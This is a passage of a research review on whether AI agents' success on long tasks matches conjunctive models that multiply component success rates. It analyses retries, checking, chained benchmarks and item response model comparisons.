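A strict product assumes that one failed component ruins the task. An agent that notices the failure may be able to try again. If it gets R independent attempts at a step, its chance of failing that step is its chance of failing a single attempt, raised to the power R.

| Attempts per step | 20 steps at 97% | 19 steps at 99.9%, one at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
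| 2 | 98% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 91% |

Retries make the product behave more like the weakest-link rule because they nearly eliminate the small risks but leave much of the large one. With R attempts, each component's odds of failure enter the sum raised to roughly the power R, so with two attempts a component 3 logits harder counts as much as about 400 ordinary ones. For an exponential tail, the rate at which the changeover occurs also rises from 1 to R.

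That is only true if the agent recognises its failures. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a lower bound on success when each step has its own limit on attempts. For each step, the bound includes a second factor that extra attempts don't improve. For example, if an agent accepts a wrong result at 1% of steps, its success rate on a 20-step task can't exceed 82%, however many times it retries.

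Checking can also do harm. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the chance that a step ends up correct, where p is the chance that the agent gets it right at first:

p × (1 − false-alarm rate × breakage rate) + (1 − p) × catch rate × fix rate

An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of ten steps completes all ten 60% of the time without checks. If checks catch 80% of errors and the agent fixes 75% of those, its chance per step rises to 98% and its overall chance to 82%. If the checks also flag 5% of correct steps, and the agent breaks a fifth of those while trying to correct them, the overall chance falls to 74%.

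Retrying helps much less than it would if attempts were independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) reports that Verdent, a coding agent, solved 76% of the problems in a software benchmark in one attempt and 81% in up to three. Independent attempts would have solved 99%. The paper attributes the gap to earlier failures that stay in the agent's context and mislead it. But two other agents that started afresh each time also fell far short of the independent prediction. One solved 33% in one attempt and 50% in five, where independence would have given 87%. The paper attributes those two shortfalls to some tasks being much harder than others, which could also explain Verdent's result.

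*LEAD* found a similar problem with individual steps: a majority vote over several attempts doesn't help at the hardest steps, because the model keeps making the same mistake. If agents' retries fix scattered errors but not consistent ones, the remaining failures will be concentrated on a few hard components. This concentration may matter more as agents improve, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* noted that newer models adapt to their mistakes much better than older ones, which often repeated actions that had already failed.

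An agent may also be able to avoid a component. If it can't click on a moving pop-up window, it might close the window with a keyboard shortcut. The task then fails only if both methods fail, so being good with the keyboard makes up for being bad at clicking. Grading can have a similar effect. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) builds long tasks from chains of smaller ones, and its grader checks only the final result and the earlier results that later steps depend on. An agent can therefore complete a chain without passing every check it would face if it attempted the smaller tasks separately.

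## Do steps in agent tasks fail as conjunctive models predict?

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that agents with the sub-skills for a task do not reliably complete the whole task. A conjunctive model predicts this too, since an agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should make all four only 41% of the time. Testing the model means checking whether such agents do better or worse than 41%.

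Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, use this example and propose a measure of the gap:

horizon residual = ln(product of the parts' success rates / success rate on the whole task)

If the agent completes the four-repair task only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. A negative residual means the agent does better on the whole task than expected from its performance on the parts.

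### Which success rates to multiply

Each factor in the product is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If all these rates come from runs of the whole task, the product equals the overall success rate by definition, so comparing the two doesn't test the model. The testable assumption is that an agent is as likely to complete a step from a starting point someone else prepared as from one it reached itself. Whitely relied on a similar assumption when she supplied the correct rule of an analogy.

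*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 chains of related bugs from Python projects, 97 of them three bugs long. In one condition, the agent tries to fix each bug in code that already contains the official fixes for the earlier bugs. In another, it works through the chain in code that contains its own earlier fixes. The table averages the results of seven models, each tested with three ways of managing the agent's context.

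| Earlier bugs | First bug | Second bug | Third bug | Product | All bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officially fixed | 55% | 63% | 65% | 23% | 20% |
| Fixed by the agent | 56% | 35% | 22% | 4% | 17% |

The 4% is far too low because it counts the same failure several times. An agent that fails to fix the first bug often fails on the third as well, but by then the chain has already failed. *MemoryArena* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that success at the k-th of several linked subtasks falls as k grows, for every memory system tested, but those rates include runs that had already gone wrong.

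Agents do a little worse on whole chains than the product predicts, succeeding on 17% (second row) rather than 23% (first row), which gives a residual of 0.28. When they work on their own fixes, their success per bug falls from 59% to 37%, but their success on whole chains falls only from 20% to 17%, because most of the additional failures occur in chains that have already failed.

Even this small shortfall may come partly from how Jin and colleagues chose the chains. They kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of its bugs from a correct starting point. This removes chains with several very hard bugs but keeps chains with only one. Suppose every chain had one impossible bug, in a random position, and two that agents always fix. The success rate would be 67% at each position, and the product of the three rates would be 30%, but no agent would complete a chain.

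Jin and colleagues also looked at 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 48% of them, the agent had fixed the same bug when it started from the official fixes instead of its own earlier patches, so they blame those patches. Luck inflates this figure, because an agent with a 60% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt would fix 60% of the bugs it had failed to fix before, even if its earlier patches did no harm.

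*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger drop. Agents scored above 80% on isolated pieces of software development and at most 38% when they kept building on their own code. These scores combine how many new features work with how many old ones the agent has broken, so multiplying them wouldn't give a probability of success. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate but increasingly failed to keep the old ones working. A list of components containing only the new features would miss these failures.

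### Why whole tasks can beat the product

*APIFlow-Bench* found a large gap in the other direction. Its tasks are set in 13 simulated worlds, each a set of web services with its own records. In a typical subtask, a request fails because an access token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch a reading and report it. The benchmark has 241 standalone subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks, and 19 models attempted each one five times.

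The models succeeded on 93% of solo subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains. Multiplying the solo rates separately for each model and world, then averaging, predicts 41% for the chains, so the residual is −0.59. The 74% excludes two of the eleven worlds with chains this long because no model completed those chains. Including them lowers it to 61%.

The table compares GPT-5.5's results with powers of its average solo rate, 94.9%. The last column leaves out worlds where no model succeeded at that length.

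| Subtasks in chain | Predicted | Observed | Observed, without those worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 59% | 75% | 82% |
| 15 | 46% | 73% | 89% |
| 20 | 35% | 73% | 89% |

GPT-5.5's success rate does not keep falling between 10 and 20 subtasks, as it would if the model had a constant chance of failing each subtask. However, the observed rates are imprecise because there are about eleven worlds at each length.

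This is strong evidence against independent steps with fixed pass rates. It is much weaker evidence against conjunctive models, because a 20-subtask chain may not be a conjunction of 20 parts. The agent receives one compressed goal centred on the last subtask. The designers kept dependencies between subtasks sparse, and the grader skips earlier results that nothing later depends on. Successful runs on the nine worlds' 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. If each subtask had a 93% chance of success, a chain of only four independent subtasks would succeed about 74% of the time.

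*APIFlow-Bench* also suggests that success is correlated within a run, since a model that handles a world's early subtasks tends to handle its later ones. Suppose that an agent has a 99.6% chance at every subtask in 80% of runs, and a 66% chance in the other 20%. Its average solo rate is 93%. If a chain required all 20 subtasks, the agent would complete 74% of chains, but multiplying its solo rates would predict only 23%. A conjunctive model can produce this gap if it lets ability vary from run to run.

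*Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims the opposite, that positively correlated errors push success below the independent prediction. A two-step example shows that this is wrong. If each step fails 10% of the time, an agent completes both steps 81% of the time when the failures are independent and 90% of the time when they always occur together. Correlated failures make very bad runs more common, but they also leave more runs with no failures. Success falls below the independent prediction when something, such as a long and distracting history, makes a later step less likely to succeed even after the earlier ones have succeeded.

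For the strongest models, grading probably explains more of the gap than correlation within runs does. Their results on the same task rarely vary between runs, and requiring five successes out of five lowers their success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points. So when a strong model fails a solo subtask, it usually fails it every time, and variation between runs can't explain how it completes a chain containing that subtask. Either the chain doesn't require the subtask, or the earlier work makes it easier. No model passed one particular solo subtask in any run, which alone makes the product zero for its world. GPT-5.4-mini is much less consistent and loses 26 percentage points under the five-out-of-five rule, so correlation within runs could matter more for it.

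### Components missing from the list

Most of the failures on the nine worlds' 20-subtask chains came at the end. In 169 of the 219 failing runs (77%), the agent had made every change the grader checks for but then gave an answer with a wrong value or a missing field, or gave no proper answer. Of those 169 runs, 167 came from two worlds, where success was 4% and 18%, so they don't point to a general weakness at finishing long tasks. In the other seven worlds, success was 92%, almost the same as on solo subtasks.

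So two worlds account for nearly the whole drop from 93% to 74%. This looks more like one very hard component in each than many small risks adding up. But the final subtask changes with the length of the chain, so the answer in those two worlds might have been just as hard to deliver without the 19 subtasks before it. Comparing the same final subtask alone and at the end of its chain would settle this, and the transcripts are public.

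In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) also measure completion of a task's individual goals separately from completion of the whole task. They tested five models on 1,050 business workflows, such as planning deliveries or a social media campaign. Workflow size, measured by the text a reference solution exchanges with its tools, ranged from about 64,000 to a million tokens. From the smallest workflows to the largest, the average share of goals completed fell from 90% to 47%, and the share of workflows completed in full fell from 76% to 22%.

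Goals tend to succeed or fail together here too. On the largest workflows, Grok 4.6 completed 73% of the goals and 52% of the workflows. If goals were independent, two goals with a 73% chance each would both succeed about 54% of the time, and these workflows have more than two goals, so the success rate would be lower still. One reason goals fail together is that agents give up. Among failed runs on the largest workflows in which the agent submitted a final answer, 54% had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had over half of their allowed tool calls left. When an agent stops early, every remaining goal fails at once, so the failures aren't independent. A conjunctive model could treat persistence as a separate component.

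A run can also finish its goals and still fail the workflow. Among runs that completed at least 90% of their goals, the share that also met every requirement for the whole workflow fell from 95% on the smallest workflows to 72% on the largest. The extra requirements concern how the results fit together. On the largest finance workflows, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 86% of the goals but none of the 30 workflows. Embretson and Yang's parameter a, the chance of solving the whole item after passing every subtask, measures this kind of loss.

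Such losses also appear in short problems without tools. *AgentCoMa* (2025) combines one commonsense step with one arithmetic step. Language models usually solved both steps when given them separately, but answered only 51% of the combined questions correctly. Models trained to reason at length showed as large a gap as the others. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) uses mathematics problems with intermediate milestones and puts 33–48% of problem families, depending on the model, in its "composition gap" category. A review attributed 22–29% of those cases to grading or formatting errors, which leaves 24–37% of families in the category.

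Some of the remaining cases may be bad luck rather than trouble with combining steps. In a follow-up, a different, fairly small model received the plan and every milestone answer for 18 problems that a manual check had classed as genuine composition failures. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. This shows that the final combination is possible, but does not show that the model can do it reliably, because a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight.

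*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that makes tasks longer by adding subtasks. It covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Some of its long tasks are several independent tasks joined together, so the natural prediction for the whole task's success rate is the product of the subtasks' success rates. With a 90% chance on each subtask, going from one to two should lower the success rate by 9 percentage points and going from nine to ten by only 4, so the curve should be steepest at the start. Wang and colleagues instead describe a gentle decline followed by a sharp drop, although the robot tasks became much harder almost immediately.

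An abrupt drop suggests either that the added subtasks are harder or that the same subtask becomes harder in a longer run. An AI judge often attributed the failed runs to poor planning of subtasks, forgotten instructions and limited memory, which supports the second explanation. The judge's labels agreed well with a human annotator's on 40 runs, but labels assigned after a failure don't show that the agent would have succeeded without that error. The models tested in all four settings, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, are well behind today's best.

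### Steps that fail again and again

*LEAD* comes closest to measuring component difficulties directly, because it tested models on every move of two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places. The prompt contains the optimal strategy, and each move is a separate call that shows the model only the current position, so it is reasonable to assume that the steps are independent.

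In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move, with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but in larger puzzles a few had error rates above 50%. When the models made errors, they had usually chosen the right move but written down the new position wrongly. On its worst moves, o4-mini tended to drop one checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Both models made errors copying long rows, but mostly on different moves. A Q-matrix that marked "copy a long row" as a component would not capture this difference.

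How much voting helps depends on how often the model is right. It answers the same step repeatedly until one answer leads all others by three votes. If p is its chance of giving the right answer and it always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)³)

A 92% chance becomes 99.9%, but a 40% chance becomes 23%.

The table gives success rates on whole Checkers Jumping puzzles. LEAD, the paper's own method, also begins with votes on the next move. If the votes disagree, it has the model predict eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before. It then uses these predictions to vote on the current move.

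| Model | Moves in puzzle | One move at a time | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
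| Qwen3-235B | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Puzzle length can't explain GPT-5.2's results. With voting, it solved the 224-move puzzle every time and the 288-move puzzle 96% of the time, but it solved the 195-move puzzle only 20% of the time and the 255-move puzzle never. Once voting has removed the scattered errors, success depends on whether a puzzle contains a move that the model usually gets wrong. This is the case where the hardest component dominates the log-sum-exp formula. The evidence comes from a single kind of puzzle, though, and the models had no tools. A model that could write a short program would avoid the copying errors.

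LEAD's success also raises a problem for conjunctive models. On the hardest move of the 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started just before that move. When it started one move earlier and predicted ahead, it was right 74% of the time, and from two moves earlier it was right every time. The move's difficulty therefore depends on where the model starts. Testing a step by itself can make it look harder than it is within the whole task, in which case multiplying the steps' separate success rates will underestimate success on the whole task.

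## Do conjunctive models fit AI benchmark results better?

Another way to test the models is to leave the tasks whole, fit a conjunctive and a compensatory model to the same results, and see which predicts better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using language models' answers to questions about planning problems. The conjunctive model predicted much better, but the comparison didn't include a proper compensatory model.

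### A comparison on 1,040 planning questions

The questions come from ACPBench-Hard. Each question describes a small world, such as one with packages, trucks and planes, and lists the actions and their effects. The benchmark has eight kinds of question, with 130 of each. The models write free-form answers, which a program checks.

The main comparison used nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. Each model answered the questions in three conditions: directly, after step-by-step reasoning, and with a scaffold that let it keep notes in files while it searched. Each combination of model and condition counts as one respondent, so there are 27 respondents.

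Huang and colleagues held out a fifth of the outcomes at random, fitted each item response model to the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted every outcome once. The table shows the held-out log loss.

| Number of abilities | Abilities added | Chances multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.353 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.321 |
| 4 | 0.352 | 0.319 |

With one ability there is nothing to combine, so the two columns start from the same model. A second ability improves the fit considerably when the model combines abilities by multiplying, but hardly at all when it combines them by adding. A log loss of 0.357 means that the model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 70%, and 0.325 means 72%. The share of outcomes predicted correctly rose from 84.7% to 86.1%. The paper doesn't report how much the loss varied between the five rounds.

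### What the two abilities seem to be

The conjunctive model with two abilities gives each kind of question two difficulties, shown here relative to the average:

| Question | Difficulty on first ability | Difficulty on second ability |
|---|---|---|
| List every action that is possible now | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Find the first invalid step in a plan | 1.51 | −1.64 |
| Choose a next action toward the goal | 0.64 | −0.18 |
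| State what an action changes | 0.31 | −0.85 |
| Name a fact that every plan must make true | −0.71 | 0.64 |
| Remove unnecessary steps from a plan | −0.81 | −3.17 |
| Name an action that can never become possible | below 0 | 3.63 |
| Work out which facts can ever become true | −1.57 | 0.50 |

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which means working out whether an action is possible and what it does. They call the second ability structural enumeration, which means surveying all the situations reachable from the starting point.

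Larger models had much more of the first ability but hardly more of the second. In a regression on the logarithm of model size, the coefficient was 4.34 for the first and 0.07 for the second. Step-by-step reasoning also raised the first ability by 1.81 and slightly lowered the second.

The second ability may be flat partly because of a floor effect. On average, the models answered only 3% of the questions about impossible actions correctly, so those questions barely distinguish the models that are better at surveying. Larger models get more of the other survey questions right. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 57% of the questions about which facts can become true, compared with 29% for the average model. In the fitted model, most such gains come from the first ability, which these questions also require.

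### The missing rival

The compensatory model in this comparison, with two abilities, is

logit(P) = ability₁ + ability₂ − difficulty

Every question gives both abilities a weight of one, so only their sum matters. Respondents with abilities of (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−3, 3) have the same predicted chance of answering each of the 1,040 questions correctly. Treating that sum as a single ability gives the Rasch model. The same is true with three or four abilities, which is why the values in the middle column of the first table barely change.

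The small drop from 0.357 to 0.353 therefore can't come from a second ability. The priors, which pull each estimate toward an expected value, are a likely cause. Judging by its parameter count, the two-ability model also splits each question's difficulty into two parts. The sum of two parts that each have a prior standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the priors pull less on the total difficulty.

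A fair comparison would use a compensatory model whose weights can differ between questions. A question about the effects of one action could then depend mostly on the first ability, and a question about impossible actions mostly on the second. The conjunctive model already has this flexibility because it gives every question two difficulties. If one difficulty is very low, nobody fails that component and the question depends only on the other ability.

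Suppose one task requires only finding a record and another requires only writing a report, each with a difficulty of 0. The specialist from earlier, with an ability of 2 at finding and −2 at writing, would have these chances:

| Model | Finding task | Writing task |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities added, all weights one | 50% | 50% |
| Abilities added, free weights | 88% | 12% |
| Chances multiplied | 88% | 12% |

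Neither task in this example needs two skills, so neither is conjunctive. The model that multiplies still beats the model with fixed weights, because it can represent a respondent who is good at one task and bad at the other. The model with free weights does as well as the model that multiplies.

The advantage in Huang and colleagues' data could have the same source. Several kinds of question, such as finding an invalid step and naming an impossible action, are hard on one ability and easy on the other. Listing the possible actions is the only kind that is clearly harder than average on both. The results are good evidence that a model needs more than one ability to describe performance on these questions, but they don't show that a correct answer requires both.

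The paper's other checks don't fill this gap. Two principal components explain 88% of the variance in accuracy across the eight kinds of question. This supports a model with two abilities, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the abilities' effects multiply. They also shuffled the data 1,000 times in each of two ways, and the conjunctive model always fitted the real data better than the shuffled data. This rules out some kinds of coincidence, but neither test included a compensatory model.

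### Why the information criteria don't help

Huang and colleagues chose two abilities rather than three or four partly because the conjunctive model with two had the best AIC and BIC. Both criteria equal −2 times the log likelihood plus a penalty for each parameter, which is 2 in the AIC and the natural logarithm of the sample size in the BIC.

The published BIC uses a sample size of nine, the number of language models, although each contributed three respondents and 1,040 answers per condition. The sample size can be worked out from the model with one ability, which has an AIC of 21,244.7 and a BIC of 21,459.5. The difference of 214.8, divided by 1,089 parameters, is about 0.197. Since the AIC penalty is 2 per parameter, the BIC penalty is 2.197, which is the natural logarithm of 9.

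Going from one ability to two multiplied abilities adds 1,089 parameters and improves the fit term of the score by about 2,444. The two-ability model therefore scores better only if the penalty per parameter is below 2.245, which requires a sample size of 9 or less.

| Sample size used in the BIC | Better model | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 9 language models | Two abilities, multiplied | 52 |
| 27 respondents | One ability | 1,145 |
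| 28,080 outcomes | One ability | About 8,700 |

The AIC, which doesn't depend on sample size, favours the conjunctive model by 267. But neither criterion suits these models, because both assume that every parameter is free to fit the data. Most of the parameters here are adjustments for individual questions. Each question has only 27 answers, and the prior keeps its adjustment close to the average for questions of its kind, so a second set of 1,040 adjustments adds much less flexibility than the count suggests. Held-out log loss is better evidence because it doesn't need a parameter count, and the conjunctive model has a lower loss than the models it was compared with.

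### Supplying one component

Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to Whitely's use of subtasks. If models fail because they can't work out which facts or actions are reachable, giving them this information should help. The researchers used a planning program to compute it and added it to the prompt without giving the answer.

For questions about which facts can become true, the complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 57% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. A partial survey lowered the rate to 37%, and a false survey lowered it by 23 percentage points compared with no evidence. Gemma-4-12B showed the same pattern. When Huang and colleagues entered the assisted model as a new respondent, its second ability was higher and its first showed no clear change.

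The gain suggests that surveying is a real difficulty, but a compensatory model also predicts a gain when one ability improves. A better test would be whether the evidence helps AI models that are weak at the first component. If an AI model has a 20% chance at that component, the conjunctive model predicts that supplying the second can't raise its chance of completing the task above 20%, while a compensatory model sets no such limit.

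The results for the other survey questions fit the conjunctive account less well. Qwen3.5-27B finds the first invalid step in a plan 93% of the time without help. Since a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, the model's average chance of success on the first component of these plan questions must be at least 93%. All three kinds of survey question are easier than the plan questions on the first component, so if the evidence fully supplied the second component, the model should have answered roughly 93% or more of the survey questions correctly.

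| Question | Without evidence | With complete survey |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts can ever become true | 57% | 70% |
| A fact that every plan must make true | 54% | 52% |
| An action that can never become possible | 7% | 10% |

A list of reachable facts is only a small part of finding the facts that every plan must make true, because the model still has to decide which reachable facts are unavoidable. The last row is harder to explain. The evidence concerned which actions can become possible, so a model with a complete list would only need to name an action missing from it. Some lists may have been incomplete because the length of the evidence was limited. If that doesn't explain the result, the second ability must include something besides surveying.

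In another condition, Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B analyse its failures and try again, without giving it a survey. This raised its success on unavoidable facts from 54% to 65%, more than the survey did, and also raised its estimated second ability. That conflicts with their conclusion that the second ability depends only on who does the enumeration.

The model could also write a program to do the survey. This usually made results worse, mostly because the program described the world incorrectly. But on the 325 questions, across all eight kinds, where the program's survey was correct, the final answer was always correct too. Although these questions were probably easier, this suggests that the model fails at surveying and that using a correct survey is comparatively easy.

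Multiple-choice versions of the questions remove another part of the work, coming up with a possible answer. On impossible actions, average accuracy rose from 3% to 66% with four options, and guessing explains at most 25 points of that increase. On invalid plan steps, accuracy rose only from 46% to 49%. Generating and evaluating an answer may be separate components here, as they were for the synonym items that Maris analysed.

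Questions about planning problems with longer solutions tended to be slightly harder on the first ability (a rank correlation of 0.11) but easier on the second (−0.28). Longer solutions don't make the model's task longer, though, because most questions ask for one fact or action rather than a whole plan. The correlations also pool all eight kinds of question, so they may partly reflect which planning problems went with which kind. They are a small piece of evidence that the size of a problem doesn't explain the second ability, but we can learn little from them about agents that have to carry out long plans.

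### Named skills in ordinary benchmarks

The planning study has many questions but few respondents, whereas Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used results from 3,811 language models in *SKILLEVAL*. Their 9,523 questions came from five benchmarks of mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. They used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills each question needs, then grouped 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills to make a Q-matrix. Human annotators agreed with 84% of a sample of its entries, but they checked only whether the listed skills were necessary, not whether any were missing.

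Their model compares a language model's skills with the question's difficulty on each skill listed for that question, then passes the gaps through a small neural network. The network's weights can't be negative, so improving a skill never lowers the predicted chance of success. Within that constraint, the network learns from the data how skills combine, and the combination can be conjunctive for some questions and compensatory for others.

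Arda and colleagues give one example of each. The first is a reasoning question about people trading books, which requires tracking the order of events and who has which book. The second is a writing task that requires meeting a word count and adapting dialogue into Urdu.

| Skills the language model has mastered | Book-trading question | Writing question |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% | 93% |
| First only | 33% | 97% |
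| Second only | 22% | 42% |
| Neither | 10% | 12% |

A multiplicative model fits the book-trading results closely. Mastering only the first skill multiplies the success rate by 3.3, from 10% to 33%, and mastering only the second multiplies it by 2.2. The model therefore predicts a 73% success rate with both skills, and the actual rate is 74%. Adding the two gains on the logit scale would give only 56%. DINA also fits poorly, because it would give the same rate to all three groups that lack at least one skill.

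Language models with only the Urdu skill succeed on the writing question 42% of the time, so that skill is hardly enough, although Arda and colleagues describe the question as one where either skill is enough. The question seems to depend mainly on the word-count skill, and the Urdu skill partly makes up for it when a model lacks it.

Arda and colleagues chose these two questions out of 9,523 as illustrations, and they don't report how many others are conjunctive or compensatory. Most can't be either in this setup, because the average question has only 1.5 skills in the Q-matrix. Language models that have mastered both skills are also probably stronger in general, which could raise their score on any question.

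They compared their skill model with simpler and more flexible alternatives, but didn't compare a purely conjunctive network with a purely compensatory one. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. On held-out answers to familiar questions, an item response model with one ability reached 86%, and the skill model reached 82%. This isn't a clean test of the skills, because the one-ability model estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination directly from answers, whereas the skill model inferred them from the question's text. On new questions, a neural network with unnamed abilities reached 75%, and the skill model reached 72%.

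The named skills may also add little information beyond the benchmarks' own categories. Arda and colleagues tested whether a language model's estimated level on a skill predicted its accuracy on new questions that require that skill. The correlation fell to 0.02 after they controlled for accuracy on 38 benchmark subtasks.

There is better evidence that language models have different strengths. If a single ability explained performance, the same language model would be the best choice for every question. Always using that language model gave 61% accuracy on new questions, while using the skill model to choose a language model for each question gave 66%. A compensatory model with several abilities could also produce such a gain.

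### Rated demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate how much of each skill a question needs. They used GPT-4o to score 16,108 questions on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. The method builds on a taxonomy by Tolan and colleagues that recorded only whether a task needed each capability, which amounts to a Q-matrix.

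Zhou and colleagues use these ratings in three ways, and each treats multiple demands differently. To explain a failure, they use something close to Coombs's threshold rule. In their example, an AI system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the system's second ability is 2 and the question demands 4, and the surplus of 3 on the third demand doesn't help. If the levels were logits and the absent demands were ignored, adding the gaps between ability and demand would give a 73% chance of success, while multiplying the chances of meeting each demand would give 11%.

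Each ability is estimated from questions on which the corresponding demand is at least as high as every other. The estimate is the demand level at which the system succeeds half the time, which is 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science. This method assumes that the highest demand decides the outcome, which is close to the weakest-link rule if the system's abilities are similar.

But several demands can tie for the highest. Suppose a question has three demands at level 4, and a system has an 80% chance of meeting each. If the chances multiply, it answers the question correctly 51% of the time. An analyst who selects many such questions would put all three abilities near 4, even though the system meets each demand 80% of the time.

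Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from a question's rated demands whether a language model would answer it correctly. Its AUC, averaged over 15 language models, was 84% for held-out questions and 75% for benchmarks not used in training. These results show that the rated demands are informative, but not whether they combine conjunctively, because a random forest averages many decision trees and can learn conjunctive or compensatory patterns without assuming either.

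Task length is treated as one more demand, called volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten answers are right. The arithmetic is no harder than in a single addition, but there are more chances to make a mistake. Rating volume separately lets an analyst distinguish such an exercise from one with a single very hard calculation.

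### What the agent data say

All three studies mainly test question answering. The planning study comes closest to testing agents, because a third of its respondents could keep notes in files, but even those respondents were solving short puzzles. Krsteski and Meyer have the largest set of agent results, and there the Rasch model reached an AUC of 93.7% on the outcomes it was fitted to.

Reusing those outcomes may inflate the figure only modestly, because the data contain about 70 outcomes for each ability or difficulty the model estimates. A bigger concern is how much of the score comes from broad differences between agents and between benchmarks.

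| Difficulty given to each task | AUC |
|---|---|
| Estimated separately | 93.7% |
| Average for its benchmark | 80.6% |
| Same for every task | 71.5% |

The model in the second row doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark, yet it ranks four out of five pairs correctly. Many pairs are easy to rank because a random success and a random failure often come from different benchmarks and very different agents.

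The 93.7% still leaves limited room for a conjunctive model to rank outcomes better, particularly as some of the remaining errors must be due to luck. But it isn't evidence that agents can make up for a weak skill with a strong one, because Ackerman's simulations showed that a one-ability model can fit well even when tasks are conjunctive. Krsteski and Meyer didn't fit a model with several abilities, whether added or multiplied, so their result can't show which kind would better predict the results of agents with uneven skills.

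## How can a conjunctive model be fitted to agent data?

Researchers have published most of the steps for fitting a conjunctive model to agents' results, but in separate studies. No published fit seems to combine them on long agent tasks, so the full procedure is a proposal. One agent and one composite task are enough to show what the fit has to do.

### A test with one composite task

Suppose an agent finds the right record 90% of the time when that is the whole task, and writes a correct report 60% of the time when someone gives it the record. The product model predicts that it completes the composite task in 54% of runs, or 27 out of 50. With random variation, the count should usually fall between 20 and 34.

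If the agent succeeded 40 times, the product model would fit poorly, because under that model the chance of 40 or more successes is about one in 8,000. Overlap between finding failures and writing failures couldn't explain the result either, because even with complete overlap the agent would complete at most 60% of runs, or about 30. To reach 40, it has to write a correct report in about 89% of the runs in which it finds the record. Perhaps writing is easier for an agent that found the record itself, or the composite task's grader is more lenient. A researcher could check by starting the agent from records it had found itself and grading the reports as strictly as in the solo subtask.

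A simpler explanation is that the solo rates are wrong. The table shows roughly which results would be consistent with the product model if the 90% and 60% rates were only estimates.

| Runs of each solo subtask | Composite successes out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Rates known exactly | 20 to 34 |
| 50 | 17 to 37 |
| 10 | 11 to 43 |

If each subtask were run only ten times, 40 successes would not be surprising. A full fit accounts for this uncertainty and pools evidence from many agents and tasks.

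### Finding usable data

Fitting the model requires a table with one row per run, giving the agent, the task, the final outcome and preferably the outcome of each component. Most public agent data contain only the final outcome. METR's public table, which Nguyen and Fithian used, also has a human time for every task. Krsteski and Meyer's open corpus covers far more agents, but it averages only 1.2 trials per agent and task, so it provides little information about how consistent an agent is.

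*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) used public results from four coding benchmarks. In one of them, GSO, agents must make a program at least 95% as fast as an expert's version while still passing correctness tests. Separate results for speed and correctness would give two component outcomes per run. In another, Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents attempted each task several times, but the main analysis kept only the majority outcome. That treats an agent that succeeds in three of five runs the same as one that succeeds in all five, so it is better to keep the individual runs.

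*APIFlow-Bench* is probably the best public dataset for testing conjunction, because it has solo subtasks, chains built from them, and transcripts of every run. But it includes only subtasks that a model chosen for its lower capability solved in at least three of ten attempts. This filter removes very hard components, which matter most for the weakest-link question. A researcher would also have to read the graders to see which earlier subtasks each chain actually requires.

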